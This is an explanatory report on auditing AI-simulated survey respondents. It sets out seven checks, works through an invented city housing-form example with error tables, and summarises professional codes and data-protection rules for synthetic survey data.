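The fifth check is how many of the model's replies were unusable and whether they were counted as wrong. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for probabilities on the World Values Survey, 85 percent of its replies were unusable. Among the usable replies, the option the model rated most likely was correct 18 percent of the time. Counting the unusable replies as wrong reduced that to 3 percent.

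Wang, Shan and Ku designed their audit for organisations that already hold survey records and want a model to extend them. The organisation lists the estimates it will report and how accurate each must be. It then tests the model on questions it has already asked, supplying each person's earlier answers alone, with that person's profile, and with somebody else's profile. For each attribute and type of question, the organisation counts how many real group differences the model reproduces, misses and reverses. It then chooses the version that reveals least about the respondents from those that are accurate enough. Wang and colleagues warn that the audit could become "a checkbox", because a model that passes on old questions may still fail on new ones.

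### The checks in order

The organisation should first name the decision and the exact estimate it needs. For example, "What share of women in each language community will need help with the form?" has a right answer that the simulation can be tested against, while "What do low-income women think of our form?" is too vague to test. The organisation has no reason to run the simulation if no answer would change what it does.

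Next, before seeing any results, the organisation should set the largest error it can accept. Suppose a city will open a help desk if at least 30 percent of applicants need help. An estimate that is 15 points too low doesn't change the decision if the true share is 60 percent, but it reverses the decision if the true share is 35 percent. If the organisation waits until it has seen the error, it can always choose a limit that the simulation meets.

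The third step is to test the simulation on questions that real people have answered, preferably after the model's training ended. Claude Fable 5.2's suspiciously good results on the General Social Survey show why the date matters. A simulation fails this step if its error exceeds the limit, or if it does well on old published surveys and much worse on recent ones. The test questions should also resemble the new question. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) warns against assuming that good performance on one task will carry over to another (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). The task force also points out that developers update models without notice, so a test result can go out of date while the model keeps the same name.

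The fourth step, comparison with a baseline, probably changes the verdict most often. In tests by Ratto and by Chen and colleagues, simple predictions from real data did at least as well as the models. A simulation fails this step if its group estimates are no better than giving every group the same figure. The organisation may then keep the overall estimate, but it should not report group differences.

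Another useful baseline is to ask the model directly for the population's answers, without personas. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, these direct estimates were off by 6.3 points on average, compared with 12.4 points for simulated people who ticked options, and they were more accurate in all nine comparisons. A close match with a national total is therefore no evidence that the simulated people resemble real ones. For three narrow demographic groups with no published results, neither method was more accurate than repeating the national figures.

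Fifth, the organisation should check every group the decision affects against the limit it set. The simulation fails if its error for any group exceeds the limit, however accurate the overall result is, or if it ranks the groups in the wrong order. The check has to cover combinations such as low-income women who speak a minority language, because a model can be accurate about women and about poor people without being accurate about poor women. It also needs enough real answers from each group, since the margin of error with 100 people is about 10 percentage points. If there are too few answers to measure the error for a group, the organisation should treat the simulation as having failed for that group.

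Sixth, it should repeat the simulation with the answer options in a different order. On the World Values Survey, reversing the options changed 14 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 23 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. On the American questions, rewriting the profile as a sentence changed about 9 percent of answers. Some instability is tolerable, but the simulation fails if reordering the options would change the decision. If the profiles come from real people, the organisation should also reassign them, as in the regrouping test, to see whether group differences come from the label or the person.

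The last step is to decide whether to use the simulation, correct it or drop it. A simulation that passes every check is ready for the use the organisation tested. Correcting one that fails requires answers to the new question from real people in every group that appears in the results. An organisation that can't get those answers should drop the estimates that failed.

### An invented example: one form, two languages

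The city in this example and all its figures are invented.

A city is rewriting its application form for housing benefit. Three quarters of its low-income women speak the majority language and the rest speak a minority language. The city will hire a helper for each community where at least 30 percent of these women need help with the form. It can accept an error of 10 percentage points.

To test the simulation, the city uses a survey it conducted about the old form after the model's training ended. The survey reached a random sample of 300 women from the majority-language community and 100 from the other. The city then simulates 1,000 women in the same proportions and asks whether they would need help with the old form.

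| Low-income women | Needed help, real | Needed help, simulated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | 27% | 0 points |
| Majority language | 20% | 28% | +8 points |
| Minority language | 48% | 24% | −24 points |

The simulated total is exactly right, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a perfect match. But the baseline, which gives both communities the overall figure of 27 percent, is off by 7 and 21 points, and the simulation is less accurate than that in each community. Its error for minority-language women is more than twice the limit and far too large to be explained by the size of the human sample. The model also ranked the communities in the wrong order. If the city had relied on the simulation for the old form, it would have hired no helpers, although nearly half of the minority-language women needed one.

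When the city lists "no" before "yes", the simulated figure for minority-language women rises from 24 to 33 percent. That crosses the threshold for hiring a helper, so the order of the answer options would change the decision.

An overall correction would change nothing, because the overall error is zero. Adding 24 points to the minority-language estimate for the new form would also be unsafe, because the city measured that error on different wording. The city therefore drops the group estimates and talks to real people.

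It interviews fifteen minority-language women, in their own language, while they fill in the new form. Some had given up on the old form. Several stop at the question about household income because the translation uses a word for "household" that includes relatives living abroad. None of the simulated women had mentioned this, because the prompts contained only the majority-language form.

The interviews reveal a cause, but fifteen women are too few to show how common the problem is. After correcting the word, the city asks a new random sample of about 100 women in each community to complete the form. The city can then estimate the share of women in each community who need help, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If either estimate is close to 30 percent, the city should use a larger sample or hire the helper anyway.

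### How much checking does each use need?

A simulation that is good enough for finding faults in a questionnaire might be useless for deciding who gets a service. The minimum checks in this table follow from the errors found in published tests, though no professional body prescribes them.

| Use | What a mistake could cost | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting questions | An unclear question reaches the public | A person reviews the changes, and a few real people try the questions |
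| Screening ideas | A good idea disappears before anybody sees it | A test on past ideas, with some rejected ideas also going to real people |
| Estimating opinion | The organisation misreports what people think | All seven steps, and human answers from each group in the results |
| Allocating money or services | People lose help they need | Human answers to the actual question from every affected group, with simulation used only to plan the research |

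Using simulated respondents to help draft questionnaires has the widest support. They can reveal routing errors, such as sending people without children to a question about childcare. Rothschild and colleagues list such faults among what a simulated pretest can find. The model hardly needs to resemble real people to find a routing error, which is an error whoever answers, but it does need to resemble them to show whether poorer people misunderstand a word.

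In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Kristina Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who worked on the rectification study by Krsteski and colleagues, puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000 and proposes using simulated respondents to compare question wordings before running one. A researcher might compare "How often do you eat fruit?" with a question about servings per day and another about fruit eaten yesterday. Gligorić also suggests using simulations to choose payments that would persuade hard-to-reach groups to take part. That is riskier because the model probably has the least information about those groups.

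The British Market Research Society (MRS) also welcomes simulation with reservations. Research Live's *MRS Delphi Group releases synthetic data report* quotes a description of synthetic data as "another weapon in our arsenal", alongside a warning that it can flatten diverse groups. According to MRS's *AI and Synthetic Data in Market Research* (2025), data derived from past patterns also reflects sudden changes in behaviour poorly.

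Rothschild and colleagues consider simulated respondents the riskiest of the main uses of AI in survey research, especially when they replace people altogether. They expect simulations to be least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach. If they are right, researchers will be most tempted to save money by simulating the very groups that simulations represent least accurately.

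Some organisations reject simulated answers as evidence of opinion. In May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, explained that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion (*Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026). Pew's later work on digital twins tested the method. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, takes a similar position in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. It sees promise as well as pitfalls in simulated respondents, but holds that trustworthy research still needs high-quality human data. NORC has a commercial interest in this position because it sells access to its own panel of real people.

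The two camps mostly agree about early drafting, but disagree about whether an accurate simulation could count as a measurement of opinion. It could if a poll is a prediction of what a population would answer, because then only accuracy matters, but not if a poll is a record of what people said, because then even a perfect simulation only forecasts a poll. Organisations don't need to settle this for most current decisions, because simulations are so often inaccurate for the groups that matter.

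### What do professional rules require?

Professional codes are not laws. They bind researchers who join an association, and other organisations when a contract requires it.

AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, which its members amended in June 2026, has the strictest rules on labelling. Under the code, only human beings count as participants, and researchers must identify any case that AI generated. They should not describe AI-generated data as a "poll" or "survey". Heartland Forward titled its simulated maternal health figures a "Poll", which an AAPOR member should not do.

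AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) explains that the restriction on these words applies only to data generated entirely by AI. A study that combines real and simulated people may therefore still be called a survey, but its description must make clear that not all participants were human. Such studies may become common because the software company Qualtrics now lets clients combine human and synthetic panels on one platform, according to 50+1.

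When AAPOR members release results, they must disclose how they generated the responses, how many came from humans, and how people checked the AI's work. But they only have to disclose the number of people behind each subgroup's results if someone asks, and then within 30 days. Members could therefore report using 1,000 human responses without mentioning that only twelve came from minority-language women. Anyone making a decision about a subgroup should ask for that number.

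The ICC/ESOMAR international code (2025) requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas, and how much human oversight there was. When researchers publish findings, they must disclose AI or synthetic data that played "a significant role", though they have some room to decide what is significant. The code was issued by the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a worldwide association of researchers, and is mandatory for ESOMAR's members and for members of other associations that adopt it.

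The second version of MRS's *Guidance on Using AI and Related Technologies*, still dated 2023, sets out more detailed duties. Researchers must get the client's consent before creating synthetic data, keep records of how they generated it, and tell the client which results came from AI. They must also be able to show that their conclusions are valid. In a dataset that mixes real and synthetic answers, each synthetic element would have to be identifiable.

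The word "must" in this guidance marks duties under MRS's main code, which members have to follow. The *Code of Conduct 2023* (2023) lists MRS's binding guidelines separately, and that list includes data protection but not AI, so the AI duties are binding through the main code. Harding and Corney (2026), in *Research Policy & Standards Webinar*, explain that MRS can withdraw membership for unprofessional conduct. The 2023 code remains in force while MRS revises it, with a consultation planned for late 2026 or early 2027.

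ISO 20252 is the voluntary international standard for market, opinion and social research. According to Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252*, the 2026 edition adds requirements for AI policies and monitoring, and more than 400 agencies are certified to the standard. Auditors such as CIRQ, described in Insights Association's *CIRQ Welcomes Newly Revised ISO 20252:2026 Standard*, check agencies against it. Certification covers an agency's procedures, so a client should still ask for test results for the particular simulation.

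### Religion and ethnic origin in prompts

Data-protection law, unlike an association's code, also binds organisations that are not members. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, it covers information about identifiable people, so putting a real respondent's profile in a prompt uses personal data, even if the model runs on the researcher's own computer. Using a hosted model also sends the data to another company. Invented personas based only on census totals normally involve no personal data.

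Data about religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, health and sexual orientation belong to a "special category" that organisations may not process unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain research with safeguards. Income, education, sex and language are not in this category, but language can reveal ethnic origin, so the city in the example would need legal advice before using real applicants' records.

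Removing names does not make a profile anonymous. In Wang and colleagues' Pew sample, four demographic facts singled out 0.1 percent of respondents, eight survey answers singled out 18 percent, and all twelve together singled out 90 percent. Regulators enforce this distinction. Harding and Corney describe a €5 million fine that the French data-protection authority imposed on the health-data company IQVIA in May 2026. The authority held that the company's records remained special category data because whoever held the key could still identify the patients. The case also involved failures to inform people and protect their data, and it concerned medical records rather than surveys.

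The ICC/ESOMAR professional code also requires researchers to give a supplier only the personal data it needs and to respect people's requests not to have their data reused. MRS requires researchers to get participants' consent before using their personal data to build synthetic data models. Consent to a survey may not be enough, since few people who answer one expect a model to answer further questions for them.

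The models were worst at using the most sensitive personal facts. Even when the prompt included religion, the median model showed attitude gaps between religious groups that were a median of 0 percent of their real size in the Pew survey. For ethnic origin in the national identity survey, the figure was 1 percent, and almost half of the ethnic differences that the models did show were in the wrong direction. For household income, the figure was 71 percent.

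For estimates of the whole population, adding people's real profiles to a prompt that contained their earlier answers reduced the median model's error by less than one percentage point. For the models that researchers can run themselves, census profiles or invented personas worked about as well as real profiles. An organisation that needs only a national total can therefore leave real profiles out of the prompt. It should include religion or ethnic origin only if it plans to compare those groups, has a legal basis for using the data, and has shown on earlier questions that the model gets the comparison right.
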